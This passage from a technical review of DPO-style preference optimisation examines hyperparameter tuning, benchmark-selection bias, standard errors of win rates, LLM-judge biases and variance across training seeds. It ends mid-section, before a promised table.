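Other experiments also favour low betas for DPO. *Not All Preferences are What You Need for Post-Training* (2025) found that 0.01 worked better than 0.05 or 0.1 for a model with half a billion parameters. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (Liao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested several betas on Mistral 7B and found that only 0.01 did fairly well on MT-Bench. With some of the other values, DPO scored below the SFT model, although the training curves looked alike. MT-Bench separates methods poorly, so the exact ranking of those betas is uncertain.

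*An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) tuned DPO for a model that decides whether two sentences are paraphrases. A beta of 0.2 worked best, so the best value is not always low, but neither beta nor the learning rate changed the results much. The starting model had already gone through nine passes of SFT on the same task, which may have left DPO little to improve.

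SimPO's margin can have a much larger effect. Fan and colleagues trained a Pythia 2.8B model with SimPO on pairs of responses of similar quality, and lowering the margin from 6 to 1 raised the win rate from 3.2% to 49.5%. On pairs with a clear winner, where they used a higher beta, the same change lowered the win rate from 31.5% to 30.2%. A margin of 6 is well above the range Meng and colleagues searched, but the experiment shows that one bad setting can sharply reduce a method's win rate on one dataset and barely change it on another.

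### Why beta and the learning rate must be tuned together

A search that compares betas at one fixed learning rate can pick the wrong beta. The slope of DPO's loss with respect to the gap $h$ is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial h} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)$$

At the start of training $h$ is zero and the slope is $-\beta/2$. Dividing beta by ten therefore makes the first updates ten times smaller under plain gradient descent, much as a lower learning rate would. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, worked out how this limits the usual account of beta, in which a lower value lets the model move further from the reference model. Suppose that training on a pair effectively stops when the size of the slope falls below a small threshold $\varepsilon$. Solving for the gap at that moment gives

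$$h^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{\beta}{\varepsilon} - 1\right)$$

With an invented slope threshold of 0.001, the gap reaches about 46 at a beta of 0.1, 147 at 0.02 and 280 at 0.0046. At a beta of 0.002 or below, the slope is too small from the start, so the model never changes.

Kruzhilov found the same pattern in experiments with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, run with five seeds. Per-token drift from the reference model was 0.83 at a beta of 0.002 and 0.54 at 0.01, but at very small betas the model hardly moved. Those runs used plain gradient descent. The adaptive optimisers common in this literature rescale their updates, which partly hides the problem, though Kruzhilov also observed it with one of them at very small betas. A two-stage search like the one in *Pre-DPO* could therefore discard a low beta that needed a higher learning rate.

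The same formula shows that the beta with the lowest validation loss need not produce the best model, so this quick way of choosing beta is unreliable. DPO's loss depends only on the product of beta and the gap. A gap of 5 at a beta of 0.1 and a gap of 50 at a beta of 0.01 therefore both give a loss of 0.47, even though the second model has moved ten times as far.

Mahadik, Golebiowski and Salinas (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, tested a dense grid of settings on models of several sizes from one family. The settings with the lowest validation loss corresponded only weakly to those with the best benchmark scores. The best learning rate changed with model size, and good settings for one dataset did not carry over to another. A DPO baseline that reuses settings from an earlier paper on a new model or dataset is therefore probably weaker than it could be. Mahadik and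 colleagues also found that checkpoints saved partway through training can help identify promising settings early, which reduces the compute needed for retuning.

### Losses that promise less tuning

Two of the 2026 papers respond with losses designed to need less tuning. Fan and colleagues set ξ-DPO's single target by measuring the gap between the starting model's scores for the two responses in each training pair. They place the target above 95% of these gaps if a strong reward model ranked the pairs, or above 99.9% if a weaker one did. Lowering the percentages to 90% and 97% reduced the AlpacaEval 2 score from 57.5% to 56.4% on the Llama 3 chat model and from 33.2% to 32.4% on the Mistral one.

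That sensitivity is mild, but it is as large as some of the reported gains. ξ-DPO's 0.9-point lead over AlphaDPO on the Mistral chat model would have shrunk to 0.1 at the lowest percentage tested. In both tests, the percentage that Fan and colleagues used for their main results also gave the best score.

Liao and colleagues' method, RMiPO, keeps SimPO's beta but computes a separate margin for each pair during training. They acknowledge that beta must still lie in a reasonable range. They say they tuned every baseline extensively. However, their AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench scores for the starting models and for DPO, SLiC-HF, IPO, KTO, CPO and SimPO, 84 numbers in all, are identical to those in the SimPO paper. They evidently reused those 2024 results, so RMiPO's leads of 7.0 to 11.3 points over DPO are not measured against a newly tuned baseline. Against SimPER, an earlier loss with no hyperparameters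 of its own, RMiPO's results range from 0.1 points behind to 0.6 ahead.

### Choosing settings on the benchmark itself

Using the same benchmark to choose settings and report results can also inflate the reported score. Suppose that 12 settings all have a true win rate of 15%, and that noise in the measured scores has a standard deviation of one point. The best will score about 16.6% on average, but its expected score on new prompts is 15%, because the noise that raised its first score does not carry over. Researchers can remove this inflation by choosing settings on one set of prompts and reporting results on another. Repeated tuning on AlpacaEval 2 may also favour settings that suit its judge's biases. That gain would persist on new prompts with the same judge, but not with a different one.

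*Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) proposes two methods that use ratings of the responses, ML-RDPO and RDPO (unrelated to R-DPO). For each method, the researchers trained five versions of a Zephyr 7B model with different settings and kept the one with the best AlpacaEval win rate against the reference model. ML-RDPO's scores ranged from 2.4% to 23.5%, and RDPO's from 11.7% to 23.4%. The standard errors of the better runs were about 1.5 points, so most of the variation reflects real differences between settings rather than luck. The worst ML-RDPO model scored far below the SFT model, which scored 15.1%. The best settings were different for another family of models.

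Explicit statements of this kind are less common than omissions. Meng and colleagues, Pan and colleagues, and Liao and colleagues all describe searching for the best settings but do not name the data they used to compare them. Meng and colleagues say that they report each baseline's best performance, which suggests, but does not establish, that they chose settings on the benchmarks. The paraphrase study used a separate development set. These papers are not a random sample, so they cannot show how common the practice is across the field.

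Tuning on a held-out set helps only if the measure used tracks what the researchers care about. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) chose settings by reward accuracy, the share of validation pairs in which the model's implicit reward is higher for the better response. Reward accuracy was always highest at the smallest beta, 0.01, so the researchers also trained models at 0.05 and 0.5 to compare the methods more fully. Meng and colleagues had already found with SimPO that raising the margin kept increasing reward accuracy on held-out pairs, while the AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose and then fell, so choosing by reward accuracy would have given them too large a margin.

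Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, used a better procedure. They chose hyperparameters and checkpoints on held-out validation data, so luck in the search does not inflate the final scores. They then reported the mean and standard deviation of AlpacaEval win rates over three training seeds. Their new method, controlled DPO, starts by raising the probability of the better responses and gradually shifts to lowering that of the worse ones. They tuned the start and end of this shift for each of three models but kept beta at 0.1 throughout. The new method therefore still had two more tuned settings than DPO, and a lower beta might have helped the baseline.

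### Reporting the score at every budget

To make tuning budgets visible, *Show Your Work* (Dodge et al., 2019) proposes that researchers report the best validation score they would expect after one trial, two trials and so on, instead of a single best score. If $F(v)$ is the probability that a randomly chosen setting scores at most $v$, then the probability that the best of $n$ such settings scores at most $v$ is $F(v)^n$. Researchers can estimate the whole curve of expected best scores from runs they have already done, so it requires no extra training.

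The five scores for each of the two rating-based methods make a small example. Averaging the best score over every possible choice of one, two, three or five settings gives:

| Settings tried | RDPO | ML-RDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.8 | 16.4 |
| 2 | 19.4 | 20.8 |
| 3 | 21.0 | 21.9 |
| 5 | 23.4 | 23.5 |

With one trial RDPO is slightly ahead, with two ML-RDPO leads by 1.4 points, and with all five they are level. These differences are within the noise, but the rise of about 7 points in each method's score from one trial to five is larger than the noise. A paper that gave one method five trials and the other only one would report a gain of roughly 7 points, even though the two perform equally well when both get five.

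*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020) describes the same danger in comparisons of model size, where a small model can look better than a large one on a small tuning budget and worse on a larger one. The curve's formula also assumes that researchers draw settings at random, whereas most preference optimisation papers use grids chosen by hand. And the curve covers only the range searched, so if the grid omits a beta of 0.005, DPO's curve levels off too low however many trials it includes.

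### The case for methods that work at default settings

One reasonable objection to comparing methods only after full tuning is that it hides the advantage of a method that does well at its default settings. Developers who can do only one or two training runs are better off with such a method than with one that needs 15 runs to catch up. DPO seems to lack this advantage, because its best beta varied tenfold between the set-ups in *Pre-DPO* and its settings transferred poorly between datasets in Mahadik and colleagues' experiments.

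But the objection supports a claim about small budgets, and a paper that makes this claim should give both methods the same small budget. Comparing a new method tuned over dozens of runs with DPO at a common default does not do this. The defaults also have to work on data that wasn't used to choose them. SimPO's may not, since Meng and colleagues recommend margins between 0.5 and 1.5, but their own best margins were 1.6 on Mistral-Base and 0.3 on Mistral-Instruct.

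ξ-DPO has a better claim, since its target follows from a rule and its scores change little when the rule does. Fan and colleagues also tested the rule in their database-query experiment, where correctness does not depend on a judge's taste.

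## How noisy is a single benchmark score?

Evaluation noise can change a well-tuned model's win rate even if the model is not retrained. A lead over DPO is hard to interpret without knowing how large that noise is.

### What moves the score of a fixed model

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, define win rate as an average over prompts, responses and verdicts:

$$\text{win rate} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_0}\big[P(y \text{ beats } y_0 \mid x)\big]$$

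Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ the tested model's response, $y_0$ the comparison model's response, and $P$ the probability that the judge prefers $y$. A benchmark estimates this average from a limited set of prompts, usually with one response per model and one verdict on each pair.

Chance affects every step of producing a benchmark score. A different list of questions might include more that the model handles well. The responses vary too, because Meng and colleagues sampled them for AlpacaEval 2 at temperatures between 0.5 and 0.9, so each token was chosen partly at random. The judge is also inconsistent. In the MT-Bench experiments described earlier, GPT-4 often changed its verdict when the same two answers appeared in the opposite order.

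Changing the judge can shift every score in the same direction. On MT-Bench, Meng and colleagues' Mistral-Base models all scored 1.3 to 1.7 points higher with GPT-4 as judge than with GPT-4 Turbo. Such leniency does little harm when the same judge scores two methods, because it raises both scores. A bias towards long or heavily formatted answers is more damaging, because one method may produce more of them.

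### The standard error of a win rate

The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the score that an unlimited supply of similar prompts would give. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives it by treating the prompts as a random sample from a much larger imaginary pool. Let $s_i$ be the score on prompt $i$, between 0 for a loss and 1 for a win. If the $n$ prompts are independent, the variance of their average is the variance of a single score divided by $n$. When every verdict is a clear win or loss, $s^2 = s$, so a model with win rate $p$ has a variance of $p - p^2$ per prompt. The standard error is therefore

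$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

This gives the following errors, in percentage points:

| Win rate | 805 prompts (AlpacaEval 2) | 500 prompts (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 20% | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 30% | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.2 |

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score. For a model that wins 20% of the time on AlpacaEval 2, the interval runs from about 17% to 23%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many prompts.

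The published errors for AlpacaEval 2 are often smaller than the formula suggests:

| Model | Raw win rate | Error from the formula | Published error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, Mistral-Base (Meng and colleagues) | 12.5 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| SimPO, Mistral-Base (Meng and colleagues) | 20.8 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| SimPO, Llama-3-Instruct (Meng and colleagues) | 40.5 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| SimPO, Mistral-Instruct (Yoon and colleagues) | 37.3 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
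| ConfPO, Mistral-Instruct (Yoon and colleagues) | 38.4 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The difference comes from how the judge expresses its verdict. In Meng and colleagues' configuration it gives a probability, so an uncertain judge can award 0.6 instead of 1. For scores anywhere between 0 and 1, the variance is

$$\text{Var}(s) = p(1-p) - \mathbb{E}[s(1-s)]$$

The last term is zero for clear wins and losses and grows as the judge becomes less certain. SimPO's published error of 1.2 on Mistral-Base implies a value of about 0.05 for this term, the same as if the judge had given a win probability of 95% or 5% on every prompt. Yoon and colleagues used a configuration that picks a winner on each prompt instead of giving a probability, and their errors for these two models match the formula for clear wins and losses.

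Meng and colleagues call these figures standard deviations, but 1.2 points must be the standard error of the average win rate, since verdicts on single prompts have a standard deviation of about 34 points. They report this error only for each model's raw win rate, so the length-controlled win rates used for SimPO's headline result have no error bars.

The formula also gives an upper limit on the standard error, because scores between 0 and 1 with a given average vary most when every score is a clear win or loss. A few published standard errors exceed this limit. Meng and colleagues report 1.1 for the Mistral-Base SFT model, which wins 6.2% of the time, but the limit for 805 prompts is 0.9. Yoon and colleagues report 1.3 for a KTO model whose limit is 1.0. These figures are probably mistakes, unless the models answered fewer prompts.

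Some Arena-Hard intervals look too narrow. SimPO scored 16.6% on Mistral-Base, and the published 95% interval of 15.1% to 18.0% is less than half as wide as the formula gives for 500 prompts. Uncertain verdicts could explain this only if they removed about four-fifths of the variance. Another possible cause is treating several verdicts on the same prompt as independent. Miller warns against this mistake when a model answers each question several times.

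Related questions cause the same problem. A model that misunderstands an MT-Bench question will probably do badly on its follow-up too. Miller recommends treating each group of related questions as a single unit when calculating the standard error. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, this roughly tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34.

All these calculations apply only to prompts like those in the benchmark. AlpacaEval 2 takes its prompts from five existing datasets, so a small standard error does not guarantee a similar win rate on the questions a particular product's users ask.

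### Comparing two models prompt by prompt

For a claim that one method beats another, the error of the difference matters more than the error of either score. If the two models answered separate sets of prompts, their squared errors would simply add up. On a shared set, a hard prompt tends to lower both scores, and some of the luck cancels. Miller's formula for this paired comparison is

$$\text{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2\rho\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B}$$

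where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two models' scores across prompts. An invented example shows how much it can matter. Out of 805 prompts, model A beats GPT-4 Turbo on 200 and model B on 184, a gap of 2.0 points. The strength of the evidence depends on how many of those wins they share:

| Both win | Only A wins | Only B wins | Error of the difference | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
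| 46 (unrelated scores) | 154 | 138 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| 130 | 70 | 54 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 170 | 30 | 14 | 0.8 | 2.4 |

Only the last row passes the usual threshold of two standard errors, yet a results table would show the same two win rates in all three cases. Researchers already have their scores for each prompt, so they can make a paired comparison without collecting more data. Outsiders usually can't, because papers rarely publish those scores or the correlation.

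*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) offers a rule of thumb for such cases. Across more than 100,000 pairs of models, the error in the difference between two scores was usually about as large as the error in one model's score, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.5. Wang's examples are coding and mathematics tests with right and wrong answers, so applying the rule to win rates is a guess. The rule may overstate the error for two fine-tuned versions of one model, since Wang expects pairing to reduce the error more when models are similar.

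The error on a difference between AlpacaEval 2 scores is 1.2 to 1.7 points, so the benchmark can reliably detect only fairly large improvements. The true difference must be about 2.8 times this error, or 3.4 to 4.8 points, to have an 80% chance of passing the 5% significance test. Under the assumptions in Miller's worked example, a test needs 727 questions to detect a 3-point difference this often. Miller gives the number as 969 because of an arithmetic slip.

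### A large gap and two small ones

On Mistral-Base, SimPO had a raw win rate of 20.8% (standard error 1.2) and DPO had 12.5% (standard error 1.0). If the two scores are treated as independent, the standard error of the 8.3-point difference is √(1.2² + 1.0²), or 1.6 points, so the gap is about five standard errors. If the models' scores on the same prompts had a correlation of 0.5, the gap would be about seven standard errors. A lucky choice of prompts does not explain SimPO's lead over this particular DPO model. SimPO's answers were 26% longer, but its length-controlled lead of 6.4 points would still be about four standard errors if the errors were similar.

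ConfPO's lead over SimPO on Mistral-Instruct is far less secure. Yoon and colleagues report raw win rates of 38.4% and 37.3%, each with a standard error of 1.7 points. The 1.1-point gap is about 0.5 standard errors without pairing and 0.6 by Wang's rule. It would reach two standard errors only if the models' scores had a correlation of about 0.95. The length-controlled gap is larger, at 2.1 points, but is still only a little over one standard error by Wang's rule.

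The evidence for ConfPO is stronger when all four set-ups are considered together. ConfPO has the higher length-controlled win rate in every one. If the methods were equally good and the four results independent, ConfPO would lead in all four one time in 16. The results are not fully independent, because all the models answered the same 805 prompts. The four results support a small advantage for ConfPO but do not establish it.

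Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, draw a firm conclusion from an even smaller gap. They select prompts for which a reward model scores a model's responses as clearly different in quality, and train on those with DPO. With the best 10% of prompts, a Llama 3.1 model reached a raw win rate of 37.0% on AlpacaEval 2, against a peak of 36.5% with the full dataset. They call the first score "significantly higher", but half a point is about four prompts out of 805. The error in one model's score at this win rate is up to 1.7 points, and their results tables give no error bars.

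The practical claim that a tenth of the data can do about as well still holds despite this objection, because the smaller set also led by 1.8 points after length control and by 1.2 on Arena-Hard. Guo and colleagues have better evidence for the selection rule itself. Across two models, two datasets and three scores, training on the top half of the prompts beat training on a random half in 11 of 12 comparisons and tied in the other. Most of these gaps would be unconvincing alone, and the comparisons are not independent, but noise would rarely produce such consistent results.

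### Sampling the same model again

A single score also depends on which responses the model happened to produce. Miller splits the variance of the average into two parts:

$$\text{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{\text{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{n}$$

In this formula, $x$ is the model's expected score on a prompt and $\sigma^2$ is the variance between repeated responses to the same prompt. Averaging $K$ responses per prompt divides the $\sigma^2$ term by $K$ and leaves the $x$ term unchanged. In Miller's example, where questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, two responses per question reduce the total variance by a third and four reduce it by half. No number of responses can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

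Averaging several responses per prompt often helps more when researchers also compare models prompt by prompt, because this pairing reduces the variation between prompts and leaves response sampling as the main source of noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang finds that two models must differ by 11 points to pass the significance test with one response per problem and no pairing. Pairing or averaging alone lowers this to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4. On AlpacaEval 2, five responses per prompt would require 4,025 verdicts instead of 805, which may be why few papers average over several responses.

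Miller advises against lowering the temperature to zero to reduce noise. Meng and colleagues in effect used a temperature of zero in their Arena-Hard runs by always choosing the most likely token. At that setting, a model that was right 60% of the time on a true-or-false question becomes right every time, and one that was right 40% of the time becomes always wrong. Repeated runs then agree, but scores differ more between questions. In Miller's example, this triples the part of the variance that averaging repeated runs cannot remove.

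Response sampling matters most on very small tests. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) evaluated nine models with 20 random seeds each on three mathematics tests. Two of these, AIME'24 and AMC'23, have only 30 and 40 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 and 2.5 points respectively. The seeds changed only the sampled responses, but a single model's scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME'24 and 13 on AMC'23.

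The paper's text gives the spread as a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points, but its results table shows mostly 2 to 8 for AIME'24. The larger figures probably describe the gap between the best and worst runs, since twenty runs with a standard deviation of 4 points typically span about 15. Even a standard deviation of 2 to 8 points is large enough that many reported gains could arise by chance.

Running the same model on five computing clusters also changed its AIME'24 result by up to 8 points, and changing the temperature shifted scores by as much as 15. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds for tests this small. In their re-evaluation, the three OpenRS models scored between 28.9% and 31.3% on AIME'24, compared with 28.7% for the model they started from, although their developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests. DeepScaleR, which started from the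 same model, kept a clear lead at 37.0%.

Repeating a run with different seeds still doesn't show how much the score depends on which 30 problems are on the test. For a model that solves about 29% of them, the binomial formula gives a standard error of 8.3 points for one run, while the measured standard deviation between seeds was only 4.8 points. Wang makes this criticism of seed-only studies in general. Hochlehnert and colleagues partly address it by using several tests, and DeepScaleR also led by 8 points on the following year's AIME.

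Most of these models were trained with reinforcement learning or SFT rather than DPO, and AlpacaEval 2 has 27 times as many prompts as AIME'24. The 15-point swings therefore do not carry over to chat benchmarks, but they apply to preference optimisation papers that also report a single run on a small mathematics test.

### Judge bias does not shrink with more prompts

A standard error measures only random variation. Suppose a judge's taste adds $b$ points to the measured gap between two methods, and each prompt adds independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The expected squared error of the gap is

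$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

With a bias of 2 points and a standard error of 1.4 points at 805 prompts, the typical error is 2.4 points. Using a hundred times as many prompts would reduce it only to 2.0 points, and the confidence interval would be narrow but centred on the wrong value.

Length is the best-known example. On Llama-3-Base, ConfPO beat SimPO by 7.0 points in raw win rate, which is more than three standard errors even without pairing. But its answers were 52% longer, and its length-controlled lead was only 1.3 points. Most of the raw gap therefore came from the judge's bias toward longer answers, as far as the length correction can measure that bias.

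*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compared four models that score responses and found that three had a length bias, while Skywork, a reward model, did not. It warns that overall agreement with people can hide such biases. A judge may match human verdicts on most pairs and still favour long answers whenever the choice is close.

Length control does not correct for formatting. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports style-bias scores from 0.10 to 0.76 before any correction, and warns that this bias could disadvantage models trained on text with fewer headings and bullet points. A loss function that happens to encourage lists could therefore raise a model's score without making its answers more useful. In an extreme case of the same weakness, a model that gave one fixed answer to every prompt scored highly on benchmarks of this kind.

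Replacing the judge can also change which model wins. *CyclicJudge* (2026) ranked models on MT-Bench with each of five judges, and three different models came first. Qwen tied for first when it judged itself but came last in the combined ranking of all five judges.

The gaps between DPO variants also changed when Yoon and colleagues rescored the public SimPO baselines with a judge configuration that agrees better with people. These are leads over DPO in length-controlled win rate, in points:

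| Set-up | R-DPO, original judge setting | R-DPO, new setting | KTO, original judge setting | KTO, new setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 2.3 | 3.1 | −2.0 | −5.3 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 0.5 | −3.9 | −2.3 | −3.2 |
| Llama-3-Base | −0.6 | −3.5 | −4.0 | −0.7 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 0.8 | 2.4 | −7.2 | −2.8 |

The gaps moved by 2.7 points on average, although no one had retrained the models. On Mistral-Instruct, R-DPO went from slightly ahead of DPO to well behind it. The average answer lengths also changed, which suggests that Yoon and colleagues sampled new responses, so the judge setting is not the only possible cause. Many papers still report gains about as large as these shifts from a single evaluation.

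Comparing judges' verdicts with people's is the most direct way to find such biases, but the results do not transfer easily to other settings. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) cites earlier studies showing that judges' agreement with people depends on the task, the judge's instructions, the rating scale and the model family. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), a preregistered study whose main analyses were fixed in advance, compares judges' verdicts with human votes. Its results are consistent with earlier reports that judges favour models from their own provider.

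That study also cites Brocai and Becker's work on text ranking, which found that disagreement is concentrated on pairs of similar quality. The disputed pairs therefore have little effect on a leaderboard of very different models, but they matter more when comparing DPO and its variants, whose answers are often close in quality.

Human labels could correct for a judge's bias, but *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* cites a 2025 proof that a judge no more accurate than the models it evaluates can reduce the number of labels needed by at most half. Confirming a one-point gain would still require many human labels.

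## How much do results move when training is repeated?

A standard error over prompts describes one trained model. A claim that a new loss beats DPO covers every model the two recipes would produce, and training the same recipe twice gives two different models. None of the four papers that followed SimPO's template states in its main text how many times each model was trained. If each was trained only once, the error bars leave out training-seed noise.

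### What a seed changes

A training seed is the number that starts a program's random-number generator, and it fixes the random choices in a run, most commonly the order of the data. Order matters because a pair's weight shrinks as its gap widens. At a beta of 0.1, a pair has a weight of 0.50 at the start of training, but only 0.12 if training on similar pairs has already widened its gap to 20. A different shuffle therefore changes which pairs affect the model most, and early differences carry over into every later update.

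The starting weights can be random too. Many researchers freeze the SFT model and train only small added matrices called LoRA adapters, some of which start at random values. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) varied these starting values together with the data order.

A seed can also determine the training data. In *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients*, Wu, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested a method that selects preference pairs during training, and their seeds changed both the data order and the pools of pairs the method chose from. When a recipe samples its own responses, as in SimPO's Instruct set-ups, a full repetition would include sampling them again. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) recommend using the same random choices for both methods being compared wherever possible, so that some of the random variation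 cancels out, as it does when two models answer the same prompts.

### Why more prompts cannot replace more runs

Suppose that researchers train a method $R$ times and test every model on the same prompts. The variance of the method's mean score is then approximately

$$\text{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{\sigma_{\text{train}}^2}{R} + \sigma_{\text{eval}}^2$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{train}}$ is the standard deviation between models trained by the same recipe, and $\sigma_{\text{eval}}$ is the standard error that comes from the choice of prompts. More prompts shrink only the second term and more runs only the first. (Each model writes its own answers, so extra runs also average out some of the luck in sampling responses, which the formula ignores.)

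For a difference between two methods, the variance from training doubles if the runs are independent, because each method's results vary separately from run to run. The variance from evaluation depends on how strongly the two methods' scores correlate across prompts. The table uses an invented training standard deviation of 2 points and an evaluation error of 1.4 points for the difference on 805 prompts.

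| Runs per method | Prompts | Verdicts needed | Error of the difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 805 | 1,610 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 8,050 | 16,100 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 805 | 8,050 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 805 | 16,100 | 1.7 |

Using ten times as many prompts barely reduces the error, and even an unlimited number would leave 2.8 points from variation between training runs. Ten training runs evaluated on the original prompts require the same number of verdicts and cut the error almost in half. A paper with one run per method can estimate only the evaluation error of 1.4 points, so a five-point lead would appear to be 3.6 standard errors when it is really 1.6.

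### What repeated runs have shown

The size of $\sigma_{\text{train}}$ is an empirical matter, and the published measurements differ widely:

| Study | Training | Runs per method | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | SFT with adapters, Qwen model with 36 billion parameters | 3 | 4.4 points on a Greek reasoning test |
| Wu and colleagues | Preference optimisation, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 5 | 0.6 points on the average of eight mathematics tests |
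| Wang and colleagues | DPO, three models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters | 3 | Shown as error bars in charts |
| Afrin and Shihab | DPO, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 3 | 0.0185 for the difference between two methods, in units of a judge's score |

Kirouane and Petrocheilos found the largest spread while fine-tuning models to reason in Greek. They had compared training recipes using single runs, then retrained one recipe, changing only the seed. The three models scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on the same 1,000 questions. The models always output their most likely token, so random sampling did not contribute to the spread. The 7.7-point difference between the best and worst runs was larger than any effect they had measured from a single pair of runs, and they withdrew five conclusions.

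Kirouane and Petrocheilos describe training variation as roughly twice the sampling error, which they put at ±3.4 points. If that figure is a 95% interval, the standard error is 1.7 points, and the ratio of the standard deviation between runs to the standard error is about 2.5. But three runs are too few to measure the spread well. They calculate a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points for the standard deviation, so the true ratio could be as low as 1.3.

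Two of the three runs scored similarly on the logic questions, at 54.0 and 56.2, but the third failed, scoring 35.6. The failed model also left out the requested answer line in 41% of its responses, against 10% and 3% for the others. Training noise of this kind does not follow a bell curve, and a researcher with only one run would not know whether it was a failed one. Other properties hardly changed. All three models reasoned in Greek, with a typical length of 132 to 152 words. These results come from SFT of a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, so the 4.4 points should not be assumed to apply to DPO.

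Wu and colleagues' experiment is closer to the DPO literature. They used noise-contrastive alignment (NCA), a relative of DPO that scores each response in a pair separately instead of scoring the difference between them. Their method, SAGE, trains only on pairs expected to give a large and stable improvement. Over five seeds, SAGE averaged 37.3% and NCA trained on all pairs averaged 36.1%, each with a standard deviation of 0.6 points.

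The spread is small largely because the score is an average over eight tests. For NCA on all pairs, the standard deviation was 0.4 points on CollegeMath, which has 2,818 problems, but 2.8 on AIME24 and 2.9 on AMC23, which have 70 problems between them. If the noise on the eight tests is independent, those two account for almost four-fifths of the variance of the average. Dropping them would reduce SAGE's lead from about 1.3 to 1.0 points, but would reduce the standard deviation proportionally more, to about 0.35. The evidence for SAGE on the 1.5B model is therefore stronger without these two tests, even though they include its largest single gain.

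The main results for the larger models come from one training run each, and they depend more on small tests. SAGE's average lead on the 7B model was 2.4 points, and almost three-quarters of it came from AIME24 and AMC23, where the lead amounts to five more problems solved. Repeating the training on the 1.5B model does not directly measure how much the 7B result would vary between runs.

In the three-seed comparison by Wang and colleagues, DPO on Qwen3 1.7B won 72.1% of comparisons with its SFT starting model. Controlled DPO won 83.6% to 87.9% with schedules other than the one chosen for the main comparison. On Llama 3, DPO won 67.1% and the alternative schedules won 69.5% to 77.5%. Considerable training noise would not erase the Qwen3 lead of at least 11 points, but the smallest lead on Llama 3, 2.4 points, could easily disappear in another three runs.

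### Seeds that repeat only the answers

Results reported over several seeds can come from models that were each trained only once. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) introduces RePO, a variant of DPO that also takes account of the model that generated the training responses. Its appendix "Statistical Reliability under Multi-seed Evaluation" reports means, standard deviations and 95% intervals over five seeds. These seeds control how the models sample their answers at a temperature of 0.7, and the appendix does not describe any retraining.

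On GSM8K with Qwen3 1.7B, RePO scored 79.3% and DPO 76.1% over five answer seeds, each with a standard deviation of 0.9 points. The intervals (78.3% to 80.4% and 75.0% to 77.2%) do not overlap, which is good evidence that this RePO model beats this DPO model on these problems. Using 500 answer seeds would shrink the intervals almost to nothing, but the comparison would still rest on one training run per method. Kim and colleagues correctly describe their result as robust to variation from sampling, but a reader who sees only "five seeds" may think it is also robust to retraining. Retraining would still leave some doubt about the comparison, because in the mathematics experiments Kim and colleagues searched hyperparameters only for RePO and its simplified version, which ended up with a learning rate ten times that of the baselines.

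*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) presents QRPO, which learns from a score for each response instead of from pairs, and reports reward-model scores with standard deviations over three seeds. The starting Llama model has a standard deviation of 0.0011, while the DPO model trained from it on the Magpie-Air dataset has one of 0.0003. The starting model was not retrained for each seed, so at least some of the variation must come from the sampled responses or the split of the data. The AlpacaEval 2 win rates are reported with only standard errors, and some of the leads are small. For the Mistral chat model trained with Magpie-Air, the length-controlled win rate was 44.4% with QRPO and 44.0% with SimPO.

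### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose that two methods have $R$ independent runs each and the same standard deviation $\sigma$ between runs. The difference between their means has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/R}$. As with prompts, the true difference $\Delta$ must be 2.80 times this error (1.96 to pass the 5% test, plus 0.84) to be found 80% of the time, which gives

$$\Delta = 2.80\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{R}}$$

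For five runs this comes to 1.8 standard deviations. The real requirement is stricter because researchers must estimate $\sigma$ from the same ten runs. The t-test allows for this by raising the threshold from 1.96 to 2.31, and the detectable difference becomes 2.0 standard deviations. The table applies the same correction throughout:

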